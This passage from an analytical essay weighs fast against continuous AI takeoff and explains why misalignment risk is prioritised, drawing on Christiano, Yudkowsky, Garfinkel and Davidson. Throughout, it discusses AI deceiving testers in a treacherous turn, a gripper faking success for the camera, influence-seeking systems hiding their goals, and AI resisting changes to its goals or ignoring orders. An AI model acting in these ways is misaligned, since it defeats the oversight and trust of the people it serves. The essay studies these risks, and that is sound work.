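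Yudkowsky and Nate Soares summarized the premise in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in a passage quoted in Adler's review. In their account, before a certain point the AI cannot kill everyone or resist changes to its goals. After that point it must never try, "because it would succeed". Engineers have to do all their work before that point and only find out afterwards whether it was good enough.

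Garfinkel replied that a treacherous turn is hard to imagine if progress is gradual. He contrasted this with what he called the "brain in a box" scenario, in which narrow AI changes the world rather little and then, within a day or a month, somebody has a system with roughly human abilities. In that scenario, people have only a few laboratory tests to go on. If progress is gradual, he argued, millions of systems will be in use, and some will be just capable enough to try deceiving people but not to get away with it. He gave the example of a simulated robot gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object. He also pointed out that children lie a great deal even though adults often catch them.

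Garfinkel's argument depends heavily on there being many attempts at deception. If each attempt has a 90% chance of going unnoticed, fifty independent attempts have about a 0.5% chance of all going unnoticed. But copies of one AI system would not make independent attempts, because they would tend to agree about when deception was safe and might all wait for the same moment. Garfinkel accepted that his reassurances were weaker the more sudden progress was, because there would be fewer earlier systems to learn from and less time to act on the lessons.

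*Continuity assumptions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a procedure based on a similar idea, in which developers regularly test a model on tasks that require deception. If progress is continuous, the model will not go from being very bad at these tasks to being able to kill everyone in a single training step, so the developers get a warning. Two commenters on Adamczewski's post doubted that a warning would be enough. One thought early misalignment might be obvious but hard to fix, while the system still behaved well enough to be useful. Another imagined decades of worsening accidents in which countries disagreed bitterly about what to do, with some banning the research and others speeding it up in the hope that smarter systems would help. Trial and error only works if people correct their mistakes, and a gradual takeoff does not guarantee that they will.

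The treacherous turn argument also has a gap unrelated to speed. As Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues, it explains why testers might fail to notice that a system wants to destroy the world, but not why developers would have made such a system. Explaining that still requires showing that alignment is hard.

Garfinkel compared his position to finding gaps in a published proof. The theorem may still be true, and someone may be able to fill the gaps, but the proof does not yet establish it. He estimated that his probability of an existential accident had fallen by roughly a factor of ten. He had become somewhat more worried about other dangers from AI, but not enough to make up the difference. He still thought the field should grow, partly because so few people were working in it.

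It is hard to know how much weight to give a single critic like Garfinkel, who said in his talk that he was not a technical researcher. According to *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, a sympathetic reply, the field had no good critics because the sceptical machine-learning researchers thought the arguments too obviously wrong to spend time on. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, a question session after his interview, Garfinkel said he felt that "something went wrong, epistemically" in how people had come to accept the arguments.

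### What if people control the winner?

Anyone who puts misalignment first has to think that a decisive advantage held by humans is unlikely to go badly, or would go less badly than one held by a misaligned machine.

The best argument that a misaligned AI would be worse than a human dictator is that even a cruel dictator usually wants other people to be alive, if only to have someone to rule, and probably likes some of the things they like. An AI that maximizes paperclips would have no reason to keep anyone alive. If the comparison is between a bad future with people and a future without them, the misaligned AI is worse.

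It is less clear that human rule would be temporary. Bostrom's reasons for thinking a machine's goals would persist also apply to a machine that enforces a dictator's wishes, since the software can keep enforcing them after the dictator dies. A permanent tyranny might be nearly as bad as extinction, and some people would say it is worse.

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Nielsen rejects the focus on rogue systems altogether. He argues that the basic danger is the power that superintelligence would confer, together with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, so even an obedient AI would be dangerous. He therefore worries that much alignment work, though well intentioned, speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. This strongly challenges the case for putting misalignment first, because Nielsen can accept every claim about fast takeoff and decisive advantage and still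 disagree.

### Does structure stop mattering?

A world with only one actor should have few structural risks, because a singleton has no rivals. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies for superintelligence, argues that an agent with a decisive edge could make formal checks and balances practically irrelevant. If so, improving institutions before takeoff would not help much, because the winner could ignore them.

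If the takeoff is fast, weaker AI has less opportunity before it to cause wars, entrench dictators or make people economically useless. There were also reasons unrelated to speed for giving these dangers a low priority. In his 2018 talk, Garfinkel considered them from the point of view of someone who cares mainly about the distant future. He thought AI might well make war between great powers more likely, for example by shifting the balance of power or making it harder for states to judge what their rivals would do. But it was not clear that even a mid-sized war would still make a difference many generations later. He also doubted that people would soon make irreversible decisions about AI, because apart from the major religions he could find few human choices whose effects had lasted very long.

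His other doubt was whether anybody could do much about it. An Englishman in 1780 might have guessed that industry would change the world without knowing how to make it turn out well. The same doubt applies to efforts to prevent gradual, society-wide harm from AI. Someone who shares it could stop believing in fast takeoff and still see no reason to switch to working on structural risks.

### A worked example

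The invented numbers below make the premises easier to compare. The probabilities can be added because the catastrophes are assumed to be mutually exclusive.

| Probability of each catastrophe | Misalignment | Harmful human rule | Structural failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| If there is one winner | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| If there are many powers | 15% | 10% | 20% |

If $p$ is the chance of one winner, the overall risk from misalignment is $50p + 15(1-p)$ percentage points. The other two risks are calculated the same way. The next table gives the results for three values of $p$. The last row again uses a 90% chance of one winner, but lowers the chance that this winner is misaligned from 50% to 10%.

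| Chance of one winner | Misalignment | Harmful human rule | Structural failure | Misalignment's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 46.5% | 10% | 2% | 79% |
| 50% | 32.5% | 10% | 10% | 62% |
| 10% | 18.5% | 10% | 18% | 40% |
| 90%, with alignment easier | 10.5% | 10% | 2% | 47% |

Misalignment dominates the total when the chance of one winner is 90%, but is about level with structural failure when that chance falls to 10%. Belief in a single winner is not enough to put misalignment first, as the last row shows. Someone who is 90% sure of one winner but thinks alignment is fairly easy should worry about equally about misalignment and harmful human rule.

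Even that probably understates the danger from people. In the first table, half of all single winners do what their makers want, and a fifth of these obedient winners (10 points out of 50) lead to harmful human rule. If only 10% of winners are misaligned and a fifth of the obedient 90% still lead to harmful human rule, that is 18% of all winners. The overall risk from human rule then rises to about 17%, well above the 10.5% for misalignment. Someone who thinks alignment is easy therefore has a reason to worry more about AI-enabled coups, even with the same expectations about takeoff.

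The value of working on a risk also depends on how much the work would reduce it. On the original numbers, structural failure is a larger risk than misalignment only when the chance of one winner is below about 9%. But if an extra million dollars would remove three times as large a fraction of the structural risk as of the misalignment risk, perhaps because fewer people work on structural risk, the money would do more good there whenever the chance of one winner is below about 47%. If the ratio were reversed, misalignment would stay first even if a single winner were very unlikely.

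Adamczewski described three stylised attitudes to a sudden jump. Some people think a jump is probable and prioritise AI for that reason. Some prioritise it for reasons that do not involve a jump. Others think only of the possibility of a jump, and changes in its probability would not change their minds because they see no other way to affect the distant future. A reader replied that many people act on a jump they consider unlikely, and thought the list left out those who would still change their minds if it came to look even less likely.

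If, for example, many competing powers would solve alignment by trial and error, the 15% in the first table becomes zero. At a 30% chance of one winner, the risk from misalignment is then 15%, against 14% for structural failure and 10% for harmful human rule. Someone with these estimates thinks a single winner is unlikely but still puts misalignment narrowly first. They could have lowered their chance of one winner from 90% to 30% and kept misalignment first, but at 25% structural failure would come first, at 15% against 12.5% for misalignment.

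### Racing for a decisive prize

The zero for structural failure in the one-winner row is questionable because it leaves out what competitors do while they are still trying to become the winner. A company can spend three months on safety if the delay only loses it some customers, but it may decide that it can't if the delay means that a rival controls the world. Expecting a decisive prize therefore makes structure more important before the takeoff, even if it makes structure less important afterwards.

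The effect could be large. If an unhurried project would have a 30% chance of producing a misaligned winner, and racing raises this to 50%, then 20 of the 50 points in the table come from the race. At a 90% chance of one winner, moving them to the structural column reduces misalignment from 46.5% to 28.5% and raises structural failure from 2% to 20%. The total stays the same, and an AI with the wrong goals takes over either way.

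These points meet Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for a structural cause. If the most careful company loses to a less careful one, a more careful engineer at any one company would not have reduced the risk much. The race can also happen if takeoff is continuous, because it depends on what the competitors believe. Executives who wrongly expect the winner to gain a decisive advantage would cut the same corners.

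People who work on the technical problem have a reasonable answer to this. If they found a reliable alignment method that took a company only a few days to apply, competing companies would have little reason to skip it, and the race would do much less damage. If the method took six months, most would probably skip it unless they had some way to agree to wait.

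## The case for continuous takeoff and the replies to it

The reasons for putting misalignment first are strongest if the decisive system arrives in a world that weaker AI has barely changed. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that it probably won't. He thought the disagreement was about what happens before anyone builds a very powerful AI. He expected weaker systems to have radically transformed the world by then, while his opponents, as he understood them, pictured a world much like that of 2018, except that somebody was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He pointed out that a "slow" takeoff in this sense means AI has larger effects, and has them sooner.

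### A slightly worse version comes first

Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a very powerful AI before anyone builds an incredibly powerful one. The earlier AI would already transform the world, with growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the later one would bring.

He supported this with an argument about investment. If a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier somebody could almost certainly have raised half that sum to train an AI that would merely transform the world, and collected six months of enormous profits. A fast takeoff would require every investor to miss this chance. The same applies to armies, since a rival could spend less, earlier, on a somewhat smaller military advantage and use it to take the leader's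 assets.

Astral Codex Ten notes that world output now doubles about every 25 years. Christiano expected the four-year doubling in his test to come before the one-year doubling, and an eight-year doubling to come before a two-year one. He thought an AI that could bring about 50% growth a year should come before one that could bring 100%, probably by years. In a fast takeoff, growth might go from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period of 30% growth. He chose output because he thought it was a good indicator of AI's other effects, including military ones.

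Much of the essay answers particular reasons to expect a jump, and many of the answers are that an intermediate stage would come first. If AI will one day be great at improving itself, it will first be mediocre at it. If today's AI takes years to spread through the economy and a powerful AI would take almost no time, AI in between will take an intermediate time. Christiano also doubted that a single missing insight separates weak AI from powerful AI, because such insights have played a fairly small part in AI so far. He considered nuclear weapons the biggest exception to his argument, and said he would be pretty persuaded by a case for a jump in AI that was anywhere near as strong as the case for a jump in explosives had been.

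Christiano did not think a continuous takeoff would be safe. Researchers and governments would have only a few years to learn from weaker systems, and he thought people could easily fail if they had not prepared. One reader replied that a slow takeoff might even be worse, because a safe AI would have to compete with unsafe ones already in use. Christiano agreed that neither a slow nor a fast takeoff was strictly easier to handle.

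### Why humans are so far ahead of chimpanzees

Christiano thought the best argument for fast takeoff was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's, and chimpanzees are much worse at technology and science. If tripling a brain and adjusting it slightly makes that much difference, one modest upgrade might turn a nearly useless AI into one that can take over the world.

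Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. It selects for individual survival and reproduction, and the human talent for science is close to a fluke that came with other advantages. Traits that are not being selected for often change abruptly. AI developers, however, will try to make their systems useful at every stage, so the AI counterpart of a chimpanzee would be very different from a real one. He thought it would almost certainly be powerful enough to win a decisive strategic advantage if it were dropped into the world of 2018.

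He also argued that the chimpanzee case can only prove so much. Let $E$ be the sudden jump from chimpanzees to humans. Let $p$ be the probability of seeing $E$ even though AI progress will be continuous, because evolution was aiming at something else. The fast-takeoff view can give $E$ a probability of at most 1, so

$$\frac{P(E\mid \text{fast})}{P(E\mid \text{continuous})} \le \frac{1}{p}.$$

If $p$ is one third, the jump can at most triple the odds of a fast takeoff.

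A reader offered a harder version, pointing out that ordinary people have brains about the size of von Neumann's but are much worse at making technology. Christiano conceded that his answer was a bit weaker here, since evolution came closer to selecting humans for technical ability. He then compared the gap with differences in running speed to estimate its size, and on that scale von Neumann would be like a car that goes 50% faster. When he looked up how long each 50% rise in the land speed record had taken, the rises came much closer together than he had expected, and he remarked that the analogy now seemed to undermine his point.

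Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay in a written exchange. Yudkowsky said that chimpanzees are useless because their abilities are not general. He argued that natural selection made humans good at chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, and the same brain could also build nuclear plants. Since evolution adds only a few genes at a time, he concluded, there must be designs in which a small change brings many abilities at once. He thought Christiano's reply was an argument from ignorance, in which Christiano claimed only that AI development differs from evolution and so might go smoothly. Yudkowsky wanted a worked-out curve of returns, like the one he had tried to sketch in his 2013 report.

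Yudkowsky is right that the human case shows such designs exist, but it doesn't show that AI developers will find one before they have built many useful systems with other designs. He also allowed that other kinds of AI might come first and "hang around for a few years". *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of Christiano's answer about chimpanzees, ends up only slightly more favourable to a very fast takeoff. It also argues that Christiano's continuous takeoff is much faster than any mainstream view, so settling this dispute would have relatively few implications for work on AI safety.

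### How often technology jumps

Christiano's basic argument relies on a claim about technology in general, which we can check against history. AI Impacts, a research group on the future of AI, tried to do this in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it expanded until 2020. The researchers measured each jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came. If a record had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, that was 100 years of progress at the old rate, or a jump of 95 years.

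They examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of at least ten years, including 39 of at least a century. Many of these came from patchy data in which the earlier trend was unclear. They judged that only ten events had clearly put some measure more than a century ahead of its earlier trend.

| Event | What improved | Years ahead of the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
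| SS *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of span | Over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Paris Gun | Altitude | 227 |
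| First intercontinental missile | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor (YBa₂Cu₃O₇) | Temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one such jump. The researchers had picked trends they expected to contain jumps, so this is at best an upper limit for technology in general. The 32% also covers each trend's whole recorded history, whereas only 1.4% of the new data points were jumps this large and clear. The lower figure is probably the better guide to whether any particular step will be a jump. The two AI trends were the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and the accuracy of image recognition around AlexNet, a neural network that won a 2012 competition. Neither contained a jump of even ten years, though the image result is weak because the data covered only two earlier years.

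Some of the jumps happened because a technology crossed a threshold. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that planes were gaining speed faster than ships were, but that until 1919 none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the Atlantic nonstop. The first plane to do so was about four times as fast as the best liners. Intercontinental missiles made a similar jump, because a missile that is unpowered for most of its flight has to travel at around 7,000 knots to get across. Grace thinks that someone watching the trends in rocketry could have forecast that jump.

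Other jumps had little effect on the world. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and lost money for years. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The Germans built the Paris Gun mainly to frighten Parisians, and Grace suggests that such a gun may have been possible for some time but not worth building. These cases fit Christiano's view that abrupt progress is most likely on measures that few people are trying to improve.

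Nuclear weapons are harder for him to explain away. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were around 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Grace lists several possible reasons for the jump. The weapons used a new physical phenomenon that scientists had understood only when a huge project was already worthwhile, the American government spent enormous sums on them, and a chain reaction needs a critical mass. Yudkowsky expects powerful AI to depend on a similar threshold.

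### Why precursors might not count

Yudkowsky agreed that powerful systems always have precursors, but denied that a system with 95% of the technology has 95% of the impact, or even 10%. Fermi's reactor was almost critical an hour before it became critical. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but these did not fly 80% as well as the famous one. He also asked which earlier cryptocurrency had nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions, implying that none did.

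He described two ways AI might cross a threshold. The first is the treacherous turn, in which an AI waits while it can hide only 95% of what it is doing and acts once it can hide everything. Its behaviour can therefore change suddenly even though its ability to hide improves smoothly. The second is self-improvement, which he again compared to a reactor, where a multiplication factor of 0.999 gives a very different result from 1.001.

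Christiano's reply was to ask when AI would overtake human researchers. He imagined AI that made the whole field of AI research go twice as fast, after allowing for every bottleneck. It might take another six months to double the speed again, and then three months. If the intervals keep halving, they add up to

$$6 + 3 + 1.5 + \dots = 12 \text{ months}.$$

So even a continuous process could be over within a year of the first doubling. He saw no reason why AI would overtake people only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds, when it should do so as soon as it was about as fast as they were. He argued that if some system could explode in a day, a system years earlier could have exploded in a month, and would have done so first. But he thought a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one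 day changed their minds.

Much of their remaining disagreement was about whether one group could find a path that everyone else had neglected. Yudkowsky drew on the investor Peter Thiel's idea that innovation depends on "secrets", facts that people could discover but few have. He thought Christiano had to rule such secrets out. In Christiano's view, nobody could spend a billion dollars on the crucial route to powerful AI before somebody else had spent a hundred million on it. Yudkowsky thought important inventions often come from a few people working on an odd prototype alongside a large industry, as the Wright brothers did.

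He offered AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a recent example. Christiano thought that leaps like that happen when a large laboratory enters a field that individual programmers had worked on. He expected that by the time anyone could build a world-changing AI, companies would have invested trillions of dollars in the technology, leaving few easy gains for a newcomer. He said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if total research spending rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

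### Is world output the right measure?

Yudkowsky readily accepted Christiano's test, because he expected no four-year doubling of world output. He thought growth would stay at roughly its usual rate until an AI killed everyone. He said companies could already design a vaccine in a day but then needed years to get permission to sell it, and an AI that could build houses cheaply would run into the same laws that stop people from building them. Christiano answered that there were plenty of other things to make, including factories, solar panels, robots and the contents of data centres. He thought it improbable that every country would refuse to make them.

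A world could therefore fail Christiano's test either because AI's abilities jumped or because they grew smoothly but companies and governments were slow to use them. Only a jump would leave people without weaker systems on which to practise alignment.

Kokotajlo made a related objection in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He argued from history that the point of no return, after which people can no longer change the outcome, may come before output visibly accelerates. In his example, 1700 was the earliest that an observer could have said growth seemed to be accelerating sharply, and the point of no return had already passed by then. A commenter translated the example to modern speeds. If American output doubled in 15 years and then again in seven, an observer would begin to suspect a new era of growth only at the end of the seven years.

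The pace set by the test is also less exceptional than Christiano first thought. He had believed it would be unprecedented. In work for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo then searched estimates of past world output for doublings that no doubling over four times as long had preceded. One candidate dates from around the beginning of farming, in about 9000 BC, when output had probably not doubled over the previous 24,000 years. Christiano admitted his mistake, though he doubted the figures for such early periods and suspected that later revisions would make the acceleration look less sharp.

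His confidence in a slow takeoff has fallen since 2018. Under *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a post arguing that AI may have little effect on the economy until it is about to transform it, Christiano explained his reasoning with a simple model. In the model, AI can replace people perfectly. Write $H$ for human output, which stays fixed, and $A$ for AI output, which grows by a factor $g$ each year. Output first doubles in one year when

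$$H + gA = 2(H + A), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad A = \frac{H}{g-2}.$$

The table gives the growth of total output over the four years before that point.

| Yearly growth of AI output | AI output when the first one-year doubling starts | Growth of total output over the previous four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Twice human output | 2.85 times |
| 3 times | Equal to human output | 1.98 times |
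| 4 times | Half of human output | 1.50 times |

If human output also grows by 3% a year, the middle figure rises to about 2.2. So in this model, the border between a slow and a fast takeoff is a little over threefold annual growth in AI output. Christiano thought AI output was already growing faster than that, which by itself points to a fast takeoff.

He expected several things to slow it down. People and AI produce more together than the sum of what each would produce alone, which smooths the transition. Research is also limited by chips and large experiments, so doubling the number of AI researchers would not double progress. Investment cannot keep growing at its recent pace indefinitely. But companies might put half of their AI to work on AI research, and progress would then speed up when AI could do the work of millions of people, long before it could do the work of billions. A participant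 in the discussion thought the extra gain from combining people and AI would be negligible. If so, the strongest reason to expect a slow takeoff becomes much weaker.

Christiano reported that he had raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30%, when he wrote the essay, to 40–50%. Almost all of that probability was on cases close to the border between slow and fast takeoff. His probability for the most abrupt scenarios, in which the world skips the intermediate stages altogether, had continued to fall and was below 10%. So the increase mostly reflects a change in his view of the economy.

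### Davidson's estimate

In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, AI forecasting researcher Tom Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. He weighted tasks by their economic value and counted those AI could do, whether or not anyone used it for them. He also gave estimates for AI research tasks alone. All his estimates assume that AI able to do every cognitive task arrives by 2100.

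| Length of takeoff | Cognitive tasks in the whole economy | Tasks in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | About 10% | Not given |
| Under 1 year | About 25% | About 10% |
| Under 3 years | About 50% | About 30% |
| Under 10 years | About 80% | About 70% |

Takeoff looks faster when measured across the whole economy because Davidson expects AI to automate AI research first. By the time AI can do 20% of all cognitive work, he expects it to be doing more than 20% of AI research.

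His estimate depends on how large the gap between the two levels is and how fast developers cross it. He measures the gap in *effective compute*, which combines the amount of computation in a training run with the efficiency of the methods. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that he estimated the gap at one to nine orders of magnitude, most likely around four. OpenAI's language models GPT-3 and GPT-4 were about two orders of magnitude apart. Crossing four orders in three years requires effective compute to grow about 21-fold each year. At that constant pace, one order would take nine months and nine orders nearly seven years, so the uncertainty about the gap alone covers most of the range in the table.

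Two feedback loops drive the speed in Davidson's model. Impressive demonstrations persuade investors to pay for larger training runs, and AI helps researchers improve AI, first through tools such as coding assistants and later by designing whole systems. Davidson expects AI to go well beyond human ability within about a year of being able to do everything people can. Astral Codex Ten compares this to the slopes of Everest, which are continuous but still dangerous to ski.

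The inputs are the weak points. Nobody has measured the gap, and Davidson estimated it by combining many rough considerations. A three-year takeoff also doesn't fit easily with Christiano's test. The four-year doubling of output that the test requires would have to begin before AI could do a fifth of cognitive work, or end after AI could do all of it because companies were slow to adopt the technology. A takeoff could therefore follow Davidson's continuous curve and still count as fast by Christiano's definition.

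### Where the question stands

By October 2026, world output had not yet doubled within a four-year period, so Christiano's test had not settled the dispute. Other evidence favours one side or the other, but much of it is weak because Yudkowsky's view ruled out so little in advance. When Christiano pressed him for predictions, Yudkowsky said he would not be very surprised if OpenAI's coding model Codex stagnated for five years, or if it improved sharply within two. Christiano replied that Yudkowsky should then not claim credit when events went his way.

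Christiano forecast that Codex would start out worth less than $10 million a year and then double in value every year, which gives at most about $320 million after five years. AI coding tools now earn billions. They grew much faster than he expected, but they did so through a long series of better versions, as he had predicted. He had also predicted rapidly rising investment, and the largest technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres. Yudkowsky had thought that regulation would probably keep AI from earning enough to attract trillions of dollars in investment.

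People who favour continuous takeoff have turned this into a rough calculation. Suppose someone who expects a fast takeoff thinks AI revenue will plateau somewhere between $10 million and $10 trillion a year until the decisive system arrives, with every order of magnitude equally likely. Revenue of $1 billion, roughly the 2023 figure, rules out two of the six orders and multiplies the odds of the continuous view by 1.5. OpenAI's finance chief put the company's annualised revenue for 2025 above $20 billion, which rules out 55% of the range and raises the factor to about 2.2. The result depends on the probabilities it assumes the other side holds, and Yudkowsky never accepted these. In 2021 he said he would be only mildly surprised if, ten years later, AI had become a big deal without anything like general intelligence, giving a hundred-billion-dollar AI companion industry as one example.

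Christiano was confident that competition erodes leads, and that view has held up less well. In 2021 he predicted that the chip designer Nvidia could not sustain its high prices and that rivals would catch up. Five years later, Nvidia still dominates the market for AI chips. He used the same reasoning to argue that heavy investment would prevent any one AI project from getting far ahead.

They also compared forecasts about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano gave an AI an 8% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave only 4% to the harder feat of solving the most difficult problem. In 2025, models from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Taken alone, this result should double the odds of Yudkowsky's view, because he had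 given it at least twice the probability Christiano had.

Most people should probably update less on the IMO medal. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five problems AI solved were no harder than ones it had solved before, and that the sixth was much harder than any of them. AI failed on the hardest problem, as Christiano had expected. A medal is evidence about how soon powerful AI will come, but only indirect evidence about whether weaker systems will transform the world first.

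The two questions are connected, however, because the sooner powerful AI arrives, the less time weaker AI has to change the economy. World output is roughly $100 trillion, about 5,000 times OpenAI's revenue in 2025. If that revenue tripled every year, it would take nearly eight years to match current world output. If we start from ten times as much, to allow for other companies and for the value customers get beyond what they pay, it would still take more than five years. If AI far beyond human ability came before the early 2030s, the takeoff would probably count as fast on Christiano's test, even if developers had released slightly better models every few months until then. Christiano accepted something like this. When Yudkowsky asked him in 2021 what he would think if everything went wild in 2025, Christiano said his prediction would have been wrong if that meant rebuilding the solar system,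 but not if things merely felt crazy.

Progress in automating AI research would be a sign of whether takeoff will be continuous, and an earlier one than economic output. AI companies already have their models write much of their code, but Christiano's condition requires AI to double the speed of the whole field, including experiments that wait for chips and decisions that wait for people.

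## Misalignment arguments that do not need a sudden jump

Christiano wrote the best-known argument for continuous takeoff and kept working on alignment, which is awkward for the explanation that early authors put misalignment first because they expected a sudden takeoff. A year later, in *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), he said that AI would probably not go wrong in the stereotyped way, with one malicious system surprising its makers and quickly gaining a decisive advantage. He told two other stories about what might happen if nobody solved *intent alignment*, the problem of getting an AI to try to do what people want it to do.

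### Getting what people can measure

Developers train AI by trial and error, so they need a way to score the results. In Christiano's example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and see which ones work. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice can't do this, because nobody can quickly check whether he reached the right answer. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to raise people's reported satisfaction than to help them live well.

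Institutions already favour goals they can measure, and Christiano expected AI to make this much worse. A police force might use AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safer, and the AI would eventually do this by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. Companies' AI systems would raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors would still own their shares, but advisers would manipulate them into thinking their decisions had an effect.

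People would notice some of these problems and fix them for a while. As the economy became more complicated, the problems would become too hard for people to solve themselves, and they would have to rely on systems that also pursued measurable goals. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Many people really would be getting richer, so there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper".

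This story requires AI to be better than people at reaching measurable goals, companies and governments to use it widely, and competition to discourage them from stopping. It also requires that researchers do not find a good way to train AI on goals that are hard to measure. But no system needs a decisive advantage or a secret plan, and each one can pursue roughly what its owners told it to.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher then a doctoral student at Berkeley, somewhat expected people to solve this problem by default. In a comment on Christiano's post, he pointed out that the story seems to assume human reasoning stays as weak as it is now, but people could use AI to improve it.

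### Systems that seek influence

Christiano's other story is about what training might produce by accident. Training searches through an enormous number of *policies*, or ways of choosing what to do, and keeps those that score well. If a policy aims to expand its own influence and understands its situation, it will score well, because developers keep systems that score well and give them more to do. Developers therefore can't use the score to tell it apart from a policy that has the intended goal.

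Christiano did not know how often influence-seeking would appear. It could be common, because many different goals give a system a reason to seek influence, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes a system gradually, so the system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

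At first, such systems would be useful and look harmless. If developers gave more power to the systems that seemed nice, they would be selecting for whatever was best at seeming nice. Now and then a system would fail badly, as when an automated company disappeared with its customers' money. Christiano worried that governments would not act without a clear warning, and that if they dealt well with small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one that could serve as that warning.

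In the scenario Christiano called "going out with a bang", people would eventually depend on so many automated systems that they could not recover if many failed at once. A war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster might then set off a cascade of failures. Influence-seeking systems would no longer gain by behaving well, and afterwards they would be too sophisticated to get rid of. He also described a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it.

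It is not obvious why the systems would turn on people together. Ngo objected that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would police each other. He compared them to world leaders, who could do irreparable damage if they all launched coups at once but are unlikely to do so. Dai replied that China's military commanders had done something like this in the Warlord Era, when many of them seized territory without much coordination. Ngo thought that systems about as powerful as today's companies would find it difficult to coordinate a catastrophe against the opposition of others, but that systems as powerful as countries would find it fairly easy.

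Another commenter later returned to the post for examples of what influence-seeking systems would do, found it too vague to rule much out, and became less confident in the scenario. The criticism is fair, because Christiano did not explain how much infrastructure or military force the systems would need to control before their failure became irreversible. He had acknowledged in the post that any precise vision of a catastrophe is bound to be unlikely.

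The table compares his stories with the older argument.

| What has to be true | One system takes over | People get what they can measure | Many systems seek influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best AI is far ahead of the next best | Yes | No | No |
| AI is far ahead of people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Systems hide their goals | Usually | No | Yes |
| Many systems have the wrong goals | No | Yes | Yes |
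| People use AI throughout the economy | No | Yes | Yes, unless takeoff is very fast |

The exception in the last row comes from Christiano's remark that in a fast enough takeoff the same problems would arise inside one AI laboratory instead of across the world. He considered fast takeoff a risk factor, but was "scared even if we have several years". In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he said that some risk would remain even without almost any of the factors he listed.

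### The gap between AI and people

In a comment on Adamczewski's post, Shah explained why these arguments don't need a sudden jump. A decisive strategic advantage depends on the gap between the most capable AI and the next most capable. The newer arguments depend instead on the gap between AI and people, because they hold that the more powerful side's values will determine the future.

Suppose that AI matches people at time zero and then doubles in ability every year, while human ability stays the same. The leading AI is three months ahead of its closest rival. After $t$ years,

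$$\frac{\text{best AI}}{\text{next-best AI}} = 2^{1/4} \approx 1.19, \qquad \frac{\text{best AI}}{\text{people}} = 2^{t}.$$

The leader never gets more than 19% ahead of its rival, but both are around 30 times as capable as people after five years and around 1,000 times after ten. The factors that make Hanson doubt that one project would win, such as leaks and shared standards, keep the leader's advantage over its rival small but don't reduce the lead both have over people.

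However, this argument requires misalignment to be more widespread. If there is one winner, one misaligned system is enough for catastrophe, but if there are many powerful systems, people lose control only if the misaligned ones hold most of the power. Carl Shulman, another commenter on Christiano's post, expected people either to keep control or to lose nearly all of it. But he could also imagine a lasting mixed outcome, in which AI systems took over the United States and China while Japan's stayed under human control. Misalignment could be widespread because companies that train AI in similar ways may well make the same mistakes, but the older argument didn't need this premise.

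Another premise is that people could not take back control. Christiano defended it in a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, where he imagined people delegating their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. These AIs would be powerful enough to stop anyone from reversing the change. They would also be nearly all of the "people" doing anything in the world, and they would not want to reverse it.

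Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, left speed out of the main premises altogether. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can handle a wide range of tasks as people do. Ngo's "second species" argument has four steps:

1. People will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves.
2. These AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Those goals will conflict with what people want.
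4. As a result, the AIs will gain control of humanity's future.

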